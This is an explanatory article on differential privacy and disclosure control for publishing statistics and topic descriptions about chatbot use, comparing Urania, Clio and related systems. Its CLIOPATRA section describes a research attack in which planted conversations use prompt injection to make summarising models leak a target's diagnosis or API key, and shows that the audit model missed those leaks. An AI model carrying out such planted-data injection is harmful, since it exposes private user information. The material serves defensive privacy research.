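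| What ε = 2 would cover | Sampling rate | Calculated noise per cell |
|---|---:|---:|
| One message | 1 in 780,000 messages | 2.4 messages |
| An account for a month | 1 in 7,000 accounts | 3.3 messages |
| An account for a year | 1 in 583 accounts | 4.0 messages |

For the last row, OpenAI would randomly assign each account to one month of the year and sample it only in that month. An account would still use a budget of 2 every year, or 10 over five years, so the company would need to set a lifetime limit or accept that protection weakens over time.

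The main drawback is that the figures describe the typical user instead of the typical message. OpenAI could correct for this by giving busy users more weight, but raising the weight from 1.5 to 15 would make the noise ten times larger.

If one privacy budget covers every release, one office has to track it, because nobody knows the total ε when each team sets its own. That office would have to approve blog posts, country reports and customer dashboards as well as the regular tables, and refuse a chart once the budget had been used up, which researchers inside the company will find irritating.

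Small places remain a problem even with careful accounting. If a country has 50 messages in the sample, spread over seven topics, the average cell holds about 7, and noise of 4 makes the counts nearly useless. The company can combine several months or leave the country out. Leaving it out because of its true count would reveal something that the guarantee does not cover, so the company has to base that decision on the noisy total or on population figures. The same applies when it merges rare work activities into "other". Otherwise, it can publish a noisy figure for every label on its list, including those that nobody used, because it wrote the list before seeing the data.

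## Applying differential privacy to topics discovered in the data

Adding noise to the counts is not enough to protect users when an algorithm finds the topics in their conversations. If the fictional company publishes a cluster called "Disputes over faulty cochlear implants" with a noisy count of 6, readers can tell from the name that somebody had such a dispute, even though the noise hides how many people did.

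Search engines faced this problem before chatbot companies did. Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2009), in *Releasing search queries and clicks privately*, were responding to AOL's publication of its users' search logs, which they called "well-intentioned, but privacy-unaware". They proved that a company could publish some queries, with noisy counts, and still rigorously preserve privacy. Researchers now call the general task partition selection. Swanberg, Desfontaines and Haney (2023), in *DP-SIPS*, describe it as publishing as many as possible of the items that users contribute, under differential privacy. The basic method has four steps:

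1. Keep at most a fixed number of topics from each account.
2. Count the distinct accounts that raised each topic.
3. Add random noise to each count.
4. Publish a topic's name only if its noisy count is above a threshold.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose each account contributes one topic, and only one account raised cochlear implants. Without that account, the topic could not appear at all, because the program adds noise only to topics it finds. Differential privacy allows a result that would otherwise be impossible to have a probability of at most δ. The topic appears if 1 plus the noise is above the threshold T, and Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε exceeds T − 1 with probability ½e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this probability equal to δ gives

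T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, T is 1 + ln(500,000), or about 14. A topic's chance of publication then depends on how many accounts raised it:

| Accounts that raised the topic | Chance that its name appears |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The method cannot work with a δ of zero. A topic with one account could then never appear. A topic with two accounts could be at most e^ε times as likely to appear as a topic with one, so its probability would also be zero, and the same reasoning extends to any number of accounts. A publisher that discovers names therefore has to accept a small chance of publishing a unique one. If a million accounts each had a unique topic, about one of those topics would be published with a δ of one in a million. A δ of one in a billion is much safer and raises the threshold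 only to 21.

An ordinary minimum count of 14 would remove roughly the same topics, but an intruder who had planted 13 accounts raising a topic would learn for certain whether anyone else had raised it. With the noisy threshold, the topic would be published 16% of the time if only those accounts had raised it, and 44% of the time if one real user had too. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google system behind the Recorder topic chart. It makes the same distinction and treats a plain minimum as appropriate only where users trust whoever runs the system.

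### Several topics per account

If each account can contribute five topics, removing it may change five counts, and all five topics may be unique to it. The company can divide both ε and δ by five to allow for this, which gives

T = 1 + (5/ε) × ln(5/(2δ))

or about 75 for the same ε and δ. It could instead keep one topic from each account at random and use the threshold of 14. But if everyone who raised a topic also raised four others, only about a fifth of them would still count towards it. The topic would need about 70 accounts for an even chance of publication, so the choice makes little difference.

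Gaussian noise helps more. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for it as 1 + σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With five topics per account and the same overall ε and δ, the threshold is about 52.

A popular topic such as "coding help" would pass the threshold without most of its users, whose contributions could have counted towards rarer topics. Swanberg and colleagues therefore run the basic method several times, removing the published names after each pass and using more of the privacy budget for the next. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) instead adjusts how much weight each item receives. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) studies methods that maximise the expected number of names published under a given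 privacy limit.

With one topic per account, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the definition of differential privacy limits the chance of publishing a topic that only three accounts raised to about 1 in 90,000, whatever method the publisher uses.

Even the cap on topics per upload can reveal private information if the publisher bases it on the data. Google's system can set the cap automatically, near the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. Cheu and colleagues imagine that Alice's upload belongs either to the category "normal" or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An intruder mixes it with 82 uploads that have one category and 17 that have two. The exact 83rd percentile would then be the number of categories in Alice's upload, so a cap of 2 would reveal that it belongs to "embarrassing". The system avoids this by using a noisy estimate of the percentile, computed from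 uploads that it leaves out of the final counts.

### How Urania describes clusters

Partition selection works best when people use the same words. Thousands may type the same search query, but conversations are seldom worded alike, and a language model might label three conversations on one subject "contesting a will", "inheritance dispute" and "probate conflict". When accounts are divided among several labels, a common subject can miss the threshold. Clustering groups these conversations, but the publisher then has to protect the clusters and their descriptions as well.

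Google researchers designed Urania for this purpose. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe it as the first differentially private method for summarising a collection of chatbot conversations. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and an embedding model turns the summary into coordinates.
2. A private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres.
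3. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from an approved list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. A language model writes a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

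With ordinary k-means, a cluster that holds one unusual conversation has its centre at that conversation's coordinates. Private k-means adds enough randomness to prevent any single conversation from determining where a centre lies. It releases only the centres, because a list of each cluster's members would reveal individual conversations. Some noisy centres end up far from any data. If noise pushes an empty cluster's count over the minimum size, Urania gives the cluster random keywords, which produce a description that doesn't reflect any real user's conversations.

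The approved list can come from a public dataset, which uses none of the privacy budget, or from the private conversations themselves. In the second case, a language model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation, partition selection removes the rare ones, and the model reduces the remaining several thousand to about 200. Urania uses a version of partition selection that Desfontaines and colleagues published in 2022, in which the noise has a fixed maximum. With one keyword per conversation, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this version always publishes a keyword that occurs in at least 29 conversations.

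Noise also affects which keywords describe a cluster. Each conversation can add to five keyword counts, so the noise has a scale of 5 divided by the ε for this step. With an ε of 1 and 200 keywords on the list, the largest noise on any unused keyword will typically be about 25. A keyword then needs more than about 25 mentions in the sampled conversations to stand out reliably from the unused ones, compared with about 5 mentions when ε is 5.

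### Why the guarantee is a sum

Liu and colleagues prove that the ε of the whole system is the sum of the values for the centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. One conversation can change the likelihood of a set of centres by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the value for that step. Once the centres are fixed, the noisy sizes and the keyword counts each have a similar maximum factor, with their own ε. Multiplying these factors adds their exponents. If the keyword list is also built from the private conversations, that step adds a fourth value to the sum.

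Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so keyword counts for 3,000 clusters use no more of the privacy budget than counts for a single cluster. Writing the final description uses none of the budget, because the language model receives only noisy results. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if the model does not follow its instructions, which is an advantage over asking a model to leave out private details.

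### What the tests measured

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic has not published Clio's code, so the researchers compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, which has no formal privacy guarantee. The ε totals below include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the simplified Clio's summaries that also appeared in Urania's.

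| Setting | ε for centres | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely, and it loses more than nine tenths of the topics. Urania without noise reached 0.907, so the method loses some topics on its own, but noise causes most of the loss. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest.

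Between the two weakest settings, Urania lost only 11% of its clusters but 36% of its coverage. The researchers suspect that private clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. They mostly blame the clustering algorithm, which produced fewer usable centres as the noise increased. But the keyword noise increased at the same time, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. Coverage is also measured against the simplified Clio's topics, and nobody checked whether those topics described the conversations well.

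Coverage also depended on the keyword list. At the "low privacy" setting, it was 0.589 with a list that a language model built from the private conversations, 0.514 with a list from public transcripts, and 0.461 with the list used for the table, which came from word frequencies in the private conversations. A publisher could reasonably start with the public list, since it saves some of the privacy budget and had higher coverage than one of the two private lists.

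The average similarity between each of Urania's summaries and the nearest summary from the simplified Clio stayed between 0.73 and 0.77, and was highest at the strongest privacy setting. The surviving summaries therefore resembled something in the other set, but this average leaves out the topics that disappeared, so 300 broad summaries can score higher than 3,700 specific ones.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), Google's announcement of Urania, reports that language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summary in 62% to 70% of comparisons. It omits that Urania's summaries and the ones they were compared with both averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored them separately. The preference therefore shows only that the judges found one poor summary slightly better than another. The separate scoring was a harsh test,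 though, because the judge compared a description of a whole cluster with a single conversation.

One example suggests the judges favoured breadth. A user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a specific word like "Russian" may be missing from the approved list. They suggest that people might notice the lost detail better than language models, but they did not test this.

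### From conversations to accounts

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. Someone with 10 conversations has a combined ε of 50 even at the strongest setting, which guarantees practically nothing. Knop and Liu write that the noise ensures "only keywords common to multiple users are selected", but the system counts conversations, so one busy user could supply all the mentions of a keyword. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work, along with updating the clusters and keywords continuously as new conversations arrive.

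A publisher could fix the first problem as it would for fixed tables, by choosing one conversation from each account before the system does anything else.

Work published in 2026 has not yet extended Urania to accounts or continuous updates. The abstract of *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, a June talk by a Google engineer (Pravilov, 2026), lists practical limitations and operational challenges among its topics but mentions neither extension. The 2025 version of Google's phone system, described by Cheu and colleagues, protects each upload separately, so it covers a whole user only if the device uploads once in the period. They planned to let the system combine several uploads from one user into a single protected unit.

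*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) protects whole users, but gives up discovering topics in the data to do so. The publisher fixes a list of concepts in advance, and each text contributes a total weight of at most 1 to a few of them. The system adds up each user's weights and scales them down if they exceed a cap. With a cap of 2, someone who wrote 20 mortgage complaints would count as 2. The system then adds noise, and a language model describes the leading concepts. Because the concepts stay the same, readers can compare one month with the next, which is difficult with clusters that change every time. Razeghi tested the protection for users on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chatbot conversations.

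Razeghi also uses a program to check the finished text, because a private summary can still be wrong. The program rejects any description that mentions a concept missing from the noisy results or reverses the order of two figures. It cannot check whether the noisy results match the original texts.

### Large samples and borrowed names

The largest published use of Urania shows how much scale helps. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. The paper reports results from about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. Someone with 50 of these conversations would have a combined ε of at most 2, so even a guarantee for single conversations gives most users meaningful protection here. The sample was a small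 fraction of total use, which is probably why ε could be so low. As with OpenAI's tables, the guarantee is weaker against someone who knows that a conversation is in the sample.

Some of the cluster names are surprisingly specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". Clusters averaged about 2,500 conversations, enough to withstand a lot of noise, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped those with fewer than 50. For personal images, they kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew from the media and other sources. Nobody could check the labels against the original prompts, so they treat the results as directions and rankings rather than precise values.

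They avoided the naming problem when counting references to artists by starting with the 200 most-searched artists on Google Trends. Rembrandt appeared in prompts most often, followed by Salvador Dalí. Because the names came from outside the conversations, printing one did not reveal whether anybody had typed it.

Chen and colleagues' system, SHIP, combines borrowed and discovered category names. Partition selection finds the common categories, then a language model suggests others from general knowledge without reading the conversations. The system sorts the conversations into both sets and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. In tests on WildChat at ε = 1, a language model given only the released results answered 63% of factual questions correctly with SHIP, 45% with partition selection alone and 6% with Urania. The questions were about detailed statistics, which SHIP,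 unlike Urania, was designed to provide. SHIP did no better at ε = 10, scoring 59%, so something other than privacy noise was also limiting its accuracy.

Taking topic names from an outside source makes it possible to list rare topics, but it does not make their counts useful. If the company added "Cochlear implant disputes" from a medical directory and three people had raised it, the noise could easily hide all three. This protects them, but it also prevents the public and researchers from learning whether the problem exists. Differential privacy therefore suits common topics but removes information about rare ones, wherever the names come from.

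A publisher can name most common topics under differential privacy. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from different accounts, a threshold of 75 accounts would keep most topics more common than about 1 in 3,300. Anthropic's 2025 Economic Index required 250 accounts per cluster, more than three times as many. The heavy losses in Urania's tests came from clustering and describing the conversations with differential privacy. A publisher that needs only topic labels and counts could avoid both steps by asking a language model for one short, standardised label per account, applying partition selection, and publishing the surviving labels with noisy counts.

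Someone would still have to read the labels. If 30 parents complained about a teacher, the teacher's name could easily pass a threshold of 14, because differential privacy protects only the people who contributed data. Urania keeps sensitive details out of its summaries only when few conversations share them, although Knop and Liu say that the summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. A person can read a list of 200 approved keywords in a few minutes and remove any names before the system uses it.

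## Publishing written descriptions of clusters

Most published cluster descriptions do not come from a fixed list, such as 200 approved keywords, that a person can check before a system uses it. In the 2024 Clio design, a language model writes a two-sentence description from summaries of real conversations, and the model may include a detail that only one user mentioned. Suppose the fictional chatbot company has a cluster of 800 conversations about closing a small business, each from a different account. Its description might say that users asked how to wind up a failing shop, "including a harbour bakery that owes money to its flour supplier". The cluster would pass even the 250-account minimum of Anthropic's 2025 Economic Index, but anyone on Island would recognise the baker.

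Census tables have no equivalent of a written cluster description. A census form may let people write in their occupation, but the agency assigns each answer to an official category and publishes only the category. One person changes a count of 800 by one, whereas a detail about one person can take up half a sentence of a description, however large the cluster is.

A large cluster gives people a little protection. The model that writes Clio's cluster descriptions reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster, so it has about a 6% chance of reading the baker's summary in a cluster of 800, but would certainly read it in a cluster of 50. However large the cluster is, its size doesn't protect the people whose summaries are chosen.

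### Clio's instructions and audit

A publisher can instruct the model to leave out private details, use redaction software to delete names, email addresses and similar strings, and have a model or a person audit the finished text. Clio gives the instruction both when a model summarises a conversation and when a model describes a cluster, and then audits every description.

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after each step in a run of 5,000 Claude conversations. A language model scored the text from 1 to 5:

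| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a small group | A request to improve a résumé |
| 2 | A particular organisation or community | A jingle for a start-up, with its name |
| 3 | Several thousand people | An email inviting family to Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Nobody, without a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
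| 5 | Nobody | An analogy for two kinds of list in Python |

Scores of 1 and 2 counted as private, and anything higher as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

This is a good result from a small test. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, there were about 50 descriptions. Finding no failures among 50 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. At the same cluster size, a study of 250,000 conversations would have 2,500 descriptions, of which up to about 150 could be failures. The later steps would also have to catch private information in 3,750 summaries, which is 1.5% of 250,000.

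The result also depends on the model that did the scoring. Tamkin and colleagues tested the model on 1,237 examples, and it scored 98% of them correctly. They made the private examples by subtly inserting fictional details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless descriptions. A model that detects an inserted address may still miss the bakery, which a neighbour, but not a stranger, could identify.

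Several layers protect much better than one only if they fail on different cases. Suppose each of three layers misses one private detail in ten. One detail in 1,000 gets through if their mistakes are unrelated, but as many as one in ten could get through if all three use the same definition of private information and so miss the same details. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk of correlated failures.

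Liu and colleagues tested whether someone who sees only the published descriptions could detect that a sensitive conversation was in the data. They made sets of 100 invented conversations, included one sensitive conversation about health in half of the sets, and measured how closely any published description resembled it. When a set with the conversation was compared to a set without it, the set with it had the closer match 58% of the time using their simplified version of Clio and 53% using Urania. Guessing would give 50%. They ran only 200 sets, so chance could easily explain the gap between the two systems. They note that they had not designed the conversations to be hard to hide, and that a better attack might succeed more often.

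### Searching for planted strings

Another way to test descriptions is to plant known secrets, called canaries, in the data and look for them in the output. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics, each with a 60% chance of containing invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses or unique phrases. It then clustered the conversations.

Mehta compared two ways of summarising a cluster. One lists the cluster's most characteristic words, such as "Python debugging, code errors", and the other quotes representative conversations. Mehta measured leak rates for the second method. The summaries leaked at least one planted canary in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%). Overall, they leaked 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%), because each summary quoted just a few conversations. A publisher that reported only the 2.8% would make the method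 look fairly safe, even though it leaked a canary from nearly every cluster that had one.

Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and used redaction software that searches for fixed patterns, such as phone number formats. No canaries leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. A measure of how closely the conversations in each cluster belonged together hardly changed (0.653 before and 0.662 after).

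Mehta did not test the two defences separately, but redaction probably prevented nearly all the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries. If both runs formed the same clusters, at least 30 of the 32 had leaked before, and the minimum count alone would not have stopped them. Mehta also gave the redaction software patterns that matched the planted strings, an advantage it would not have in practice.

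The test counts a leak only if a canary appears character for character. This works for summaries that quote, but a language model usually rephrases. If a user writes "my bakery on Harbour Street shut on 3 April" and the description mentions "a harbour bakery that closed in spring", a search for the original words finds nothing. Mehta gives a similar example of a developer identifiable by city, start-up and the date of a post, none of which a pattern for emails or phone numbers would catch. A score of zero therefore means that the system does not copy strings, which a publisher should certainly check, but people may still be able to recognise themselves or a neighbour.

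The minimum of 25 also counts conversations rather than people, as Mehta notes.

### When an attacker supplies most of a cluster

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack in which an outsider adds conversations to the data. Suppose a publisher releases only clusters of at least 50 conversations, and an attacker who knows a few facts about someone plants 49 conversations that resemble theirs. If the target's conversation falls into the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50 and the publisher releases it. Otherwise, the publisher drops it. The released cluster meets the minimum, but 49 of its conversations are the attacker's, so the minimum does not protect the target.

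The planted conversations also contain text meant to influence the language models that summarise and describe the cluster, so that the target's private information appears in the published description. This technique is called prompt injection.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system or any real user. They mixed 1,000 chats from WildChat with one synthetic medical chat, which mentioned a patient's age, gender, symptoms and a disease in their medical history. The attacker knew the age, the gender and one symptom, and tried to pick the disease from a list of 47. The researchers repeated this for 100 patients and four families of language models. A language model that guessed from the known facts without seeing any cluster descriptions was right 22% of the time.

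| Models running Clio | Correct when the attacker always answers | Cases answered when the attacker may abstain | Of those, correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The percentages for an attacker who always answers include lucky guesses, because the attacker falls back on the method that is right 22% of the time when no description helps. The abstaining attacker answers only when a description clearly matches the target and names a disease. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, that happened for 17 of the 100 patients, and all 17 answers were right. Guessing would have been right for four of them. A method with a true accuracy of 84% would get all 17 right about one time in twenty, so this result doesn't establish that the method is always right. Even 84% confidence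 in a neighbour's diagnosis would still reveal a great deal about them.

The attack depended on private details remaining in the summaries. Despite the instruction to omit personal information, the Claude model's summaries still included the patient's disease in 49% of cases, gender in 53% and age in 22%. Another test used a randomly generated API key, a kind of password for software, as the private fact in a request to build an app. The attacker recovered the key in 56% of cases with Claude models. In all the other cases the summary had omitted the key, so the later steps never blocked a key that a summary contained. These requests had asked for the key to appear unchanged, which made them easier targets than most.

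The Claude version used Haiku 3 for summaries and Sonnet 4.5 for descriptions. Newer models may follow the privacy instructions better, so the experiment cannot measure the leak rate of the system Anthropic runs today.

Larger datasets made the attack much less successful, because the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack found the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers it gave were still all correct, whereas guessing would have been right for about half of those patients. Under the draft European guidelines, a low average success rate such as 2% is not enough.

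### Why the audit missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's audit out of the main experiment and tested it separately on 163 clusters from which the attacker had extracted a disease. The audit is meant to remove any description that scores 1 or 2, but it removed none of the 163 clusters' descriptions, whether the auditor came from the same model family as the rest of the system or was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The audit gave 57.7% of the descriptions a perfect 5.

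The auditor explained that the descriptions contained no names or locations, that age and gender were common demographic information, and that the symptoms and conditions were generic. All of this may be true. Thousands of people are 47-year-old men with a history of lung cancer, and such a description is acceptable on Clio's scale. But the attacker already had someone in mind and needed only the diagnosis. A spouse or colleague reading an ordinary description could also have someone in mind and need only the diagnosis, without having planted anything.

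Clio's prompts list names, locations and contact details but not diseases, so one could argue that the audit did its job. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the list is followed by "and so on" and that the Clio paper makes a much broader claim to preserve privacy. Even a narrower definition would cover the API keys. Whatever the prompt was meant to cover, a publisher that wants to guard against attribute disclosure needs to give its auditor a different question, such as what someone would learn from the description if they already knew the person's age, town and job.

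Human reviewers might do better, and Anthropic's staff read every cluster in the 2026 pilot. Annamalai and colleagues also tested a version of the attack designed to look harmless to a reviewer, and with Claude models it worked about as often as the original. They measured how often the descriptions still contained the patient's age, gender or symptoms, but not whether human reviewers noticed anything wrong.

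### Anthropic's reply and the odds of success

Anthropic considers it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant conversations, because of random sampling and human review, and because the attacker would not know the sampling window or the research question. It also considered the risk of a malicious researcher, but researchers cannot run queries themselves, and the company reviews each study design and tests it on WildChat first.

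Annamalai and colleagues respond that Anthropic treated the person who knows the question and the person who plants the conversations as separate people, although a researcher, or a friend of one, could do both. Anthropic's partners began work in February 2026 and their samples came from April and May, so a member of a research team could have known the question before the sampling window opened. The window for the coding study also included the days before and after a Claude release, a public event that an attacker could use as a signal to start. Annamalai and colleagues argue that if an attacker knows these things, privacy depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, possibly millions. They cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale. They add that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger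 than the most practical one. Kairouz also helped write Urania, a competing system, but anyone can check the argument about sampling with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and the target had one relevant conversation. The attacker has to hold 49,000 planted conversations to get about 49 of them into a sample of one in 1,000. The target's conversation also has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The last column below assumes that enough planted conversations are sampled about half the time. It also assumes that when those and the target's conversation are all in the sample, the attack works 2% of the time, as it did among 100,000 chats.

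| Share of conversations in the study | Conversations to plant | Chance that the study includes the target | Rough chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 49 | 100% | 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 490 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9 million | 0.001% | 1 in 10 million |

Anthropic's argument is the stronger one for a one-off study that samples a tiny share of all traffic. An attacker would have to plant tens of thousands of conversations, or millions, and would still have almost no chance of learning anything about a chosen person. The attacker's chance is higher if that person is a heavy user, because heavy users are more likely to be in the sample.

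The paper has the stronger argument about studies that include most of the available data. If a dashboard summarises every conversation in a company's account, a curious manager who knows the reporting period might need to plant only 49 conversations. A study of a rare language or a newly launched product might sample one conversation in ten. Even a one-in-1,000 chance is too high when the private fact is a serious diagnosis and the attack takes an afternoon.

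Sampling makes successful attacks rare, but the attacker abstains when the target's information does not appear, so any answer the attacker does give is probably right. Annamalai and colleagues argue that precision, the share of these answers that are correct, would stay near 100%, but their test with extra planted conversations measured only how often the planted and target conversations clustered together.

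A publisher can sample only conversations that took place before anyone outside the company knew the question, so that outsiders cannot plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic could do this for most outside studies by using only conversations from before it received the proposal. This method does not work for a monthly series that repeats the same questions, so those releases need stronger limits on what the descriptions may contain.

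### Counting accounts instead of conversations

Clio requires a minimum number of both conversations and accounts per cluster, but the experiment enforced only the conversation minimum. With a minimum of 250 accounts, an attacker would need 249 accounts in the target's cluster. The model describing the cluster would then be less likely to read the target's summary, because it samples 50 summaries and would have a one in five chance of including the target's in a cluster of 250.

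The protection is weaker if the publisher samples conversations rather than accounts. In a sample of one in 1,000 conversations, an account with 1,000 planted conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, so about 400 such accounts would be enough to get 249 into the sample. If the publisher samples accounts at the same rate and takes one conversation from each, the attacker needs about 249,000 accounts. Automated accounts are common enough that Clio's safety runs have found networks of them, but opening 249,000 unnoticed would be much harder than opening 400. The publisher could also count only accounts that existed before the study began.

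Raising the account minimum for clusters does not stop the model from repeating a detail by accident. To catch such details, the publisher can apply a minimum to each detail as well as to the cluster. A program could list the facts in the bakery description and count how many accounts' summaries mention each one. With a minimum of 20 accounts per detail, it would keep "small business" and remove the bakery and the flour supplier. The check takes little extra work because the summaries already exist, and it addresses what is probably the most common kind of leak. However, it cannot stop every planted attack. An attacker could plant 19 accounts for each of the 47 diseases, 893 in all, and see which disease reaches 20.

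### Limiting the words a description may use

Urania's describing model receives only keywords from an approved list, not the conversations or their summaries. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a conversation from a public dataset had a summary that named Tilley Chemical Co., Inc., and described its history and services. The description of its cluster was "Chemical Company Profile: Manufacturing, Performance, and Optimization". The company's name was not on the list, so the model could not get it from the keywords. The same rule would keep API keys and the names of private individuals out of descriptions, whatever instructions a planted conversation contained.

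The drawback is vaguer descriptions. Urania, for example, put a question about converting the last character of a file to hexadecimal under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources".

An approved list of keywords also cannot protect a fact that those keywords can express. If the list includes "lung cancer" and "bakery", an unprotected selection of keywords can still reveal that the baker has lung cancer. Razeghi points out that withholding the original texts from the model that writes the descriptions is not enough if the clusters, keywords or examples it receives depend on individual records. Each of these must be fixed in advance or protected with noise.

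Fixed labels have a similar weakness, although Annamalai and colleagues accept that OpenAI's predefined categories leave little room for prompt injection to extract free text. They argue that planted accounts could push a rare category over OpenAI's 100-user minimum, making older attacks such as differencing possible. They did not build such an attack, and the noise in OpenAI's Signals tables would make it harder.

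### Adding formal noise to descriptions

Of these defences, only differential privacy has a guarantee that still holds when an attacker plants records. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the data, so it also holds if the attacker wrote them. Cheu and colleagues make the same point about Google's phone system. The system's sealed hardware cannot keep out fake uploads, but the noise limits what an attacker can learn from them.

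Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a simplified Urania. They put every possible disease on the keyword list, joined the leading keywords instead of asking a model to write a description, and published clusters of any size. The table shows how often the abstaining attacker's answers were correct.

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
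| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

The noise works by sometimes putting an unrelated disease among a cluster's leading keywords, so the attacker can no longer trust the description. At ε = 50, this was not enough to protect anyone in the Qwen test.

Both settings are far too weak to guarantee anything. An ε of 25 allows one conversation to make a result about 72 billion times as likely, so the fall in precision was only observed for this attack, and a better attack might do more damage. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values mainly for comparison with Clio's audit. A useful guarantee needs a much smaller ε. Google reported a limit of 0.04 per conversation for its study of Gemini images. At that limit, an attacker with a 22% chance of guessing the target's disease correctly could raise it to only about 23%, apart from the small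 allowance for δ. This assumes the attacker does not know that the target's conversation is in the sample.

Private descriptions lose much of the detail in smaller datasets. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to write reports on 10,000 synthetic chatbot conversations using only what each private system had released. With Urania's descriptions at ε = 1, 65.3% of the statements in the reports were correct, but the reports covered only 17.7% of the findings in the original data. Chen and colleagues' own system, SHIP, covered far more, but it may have had an advantage because they organised the correct answers into the same three levels of categories that SHIP uses. SHIP failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, which a free-text description could have mentioned.

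A publisher can use different methods for different topics. For coding or cookery, it can reasonably publish free-text descriptions if it sets a high minimum number of accounts, checks each detail and has a person read the descriptions, because a leaked detail will seldom hurt anyone. For illness, debt or immigration, it could use approved keywords with formal noise if it has enough data for them to be informative. Otherwise, it can follow Mehta's suggestion for especially sensitive subjects and publish statistics without descriptions.

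## Testing a release and reporting how it was protected

A publisher can follow all its rules and still miss a detail that identifies someone, so statistical agencies check the finished figures before publication. The US Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board has to approve releases. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) took advice from an outside panel on its methods for the 2021 census, and planned to build a checklist into the website where people make their own tables.

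The UK Statistics Authority's *Annex A. Transparency of SDC methods and parameters* (2022) describes the checklist that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses to block a table if it has too many cells or variables, too many counts of zero or one, or a category with very few people in it. In earlier censuses, ONS released a table for every area or for none. For 2021 it planned to check each area separately, so that a table of ethnic groups could be available for a large city but not for a village where it would single people out. A chatbot company could check a table of topics by country in the same way.

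A checklist covers only the problems its writers expected. To find others, an agency can use intruder testing, in which people try to uncover confidential information from the figures.

### Intruder tests on the British census

In 2005, the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked Britain's Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics. The department withheld counts below ten, but in 2011 the High Court ruled that the figures were not personal data. A key reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify a woman from the counts.

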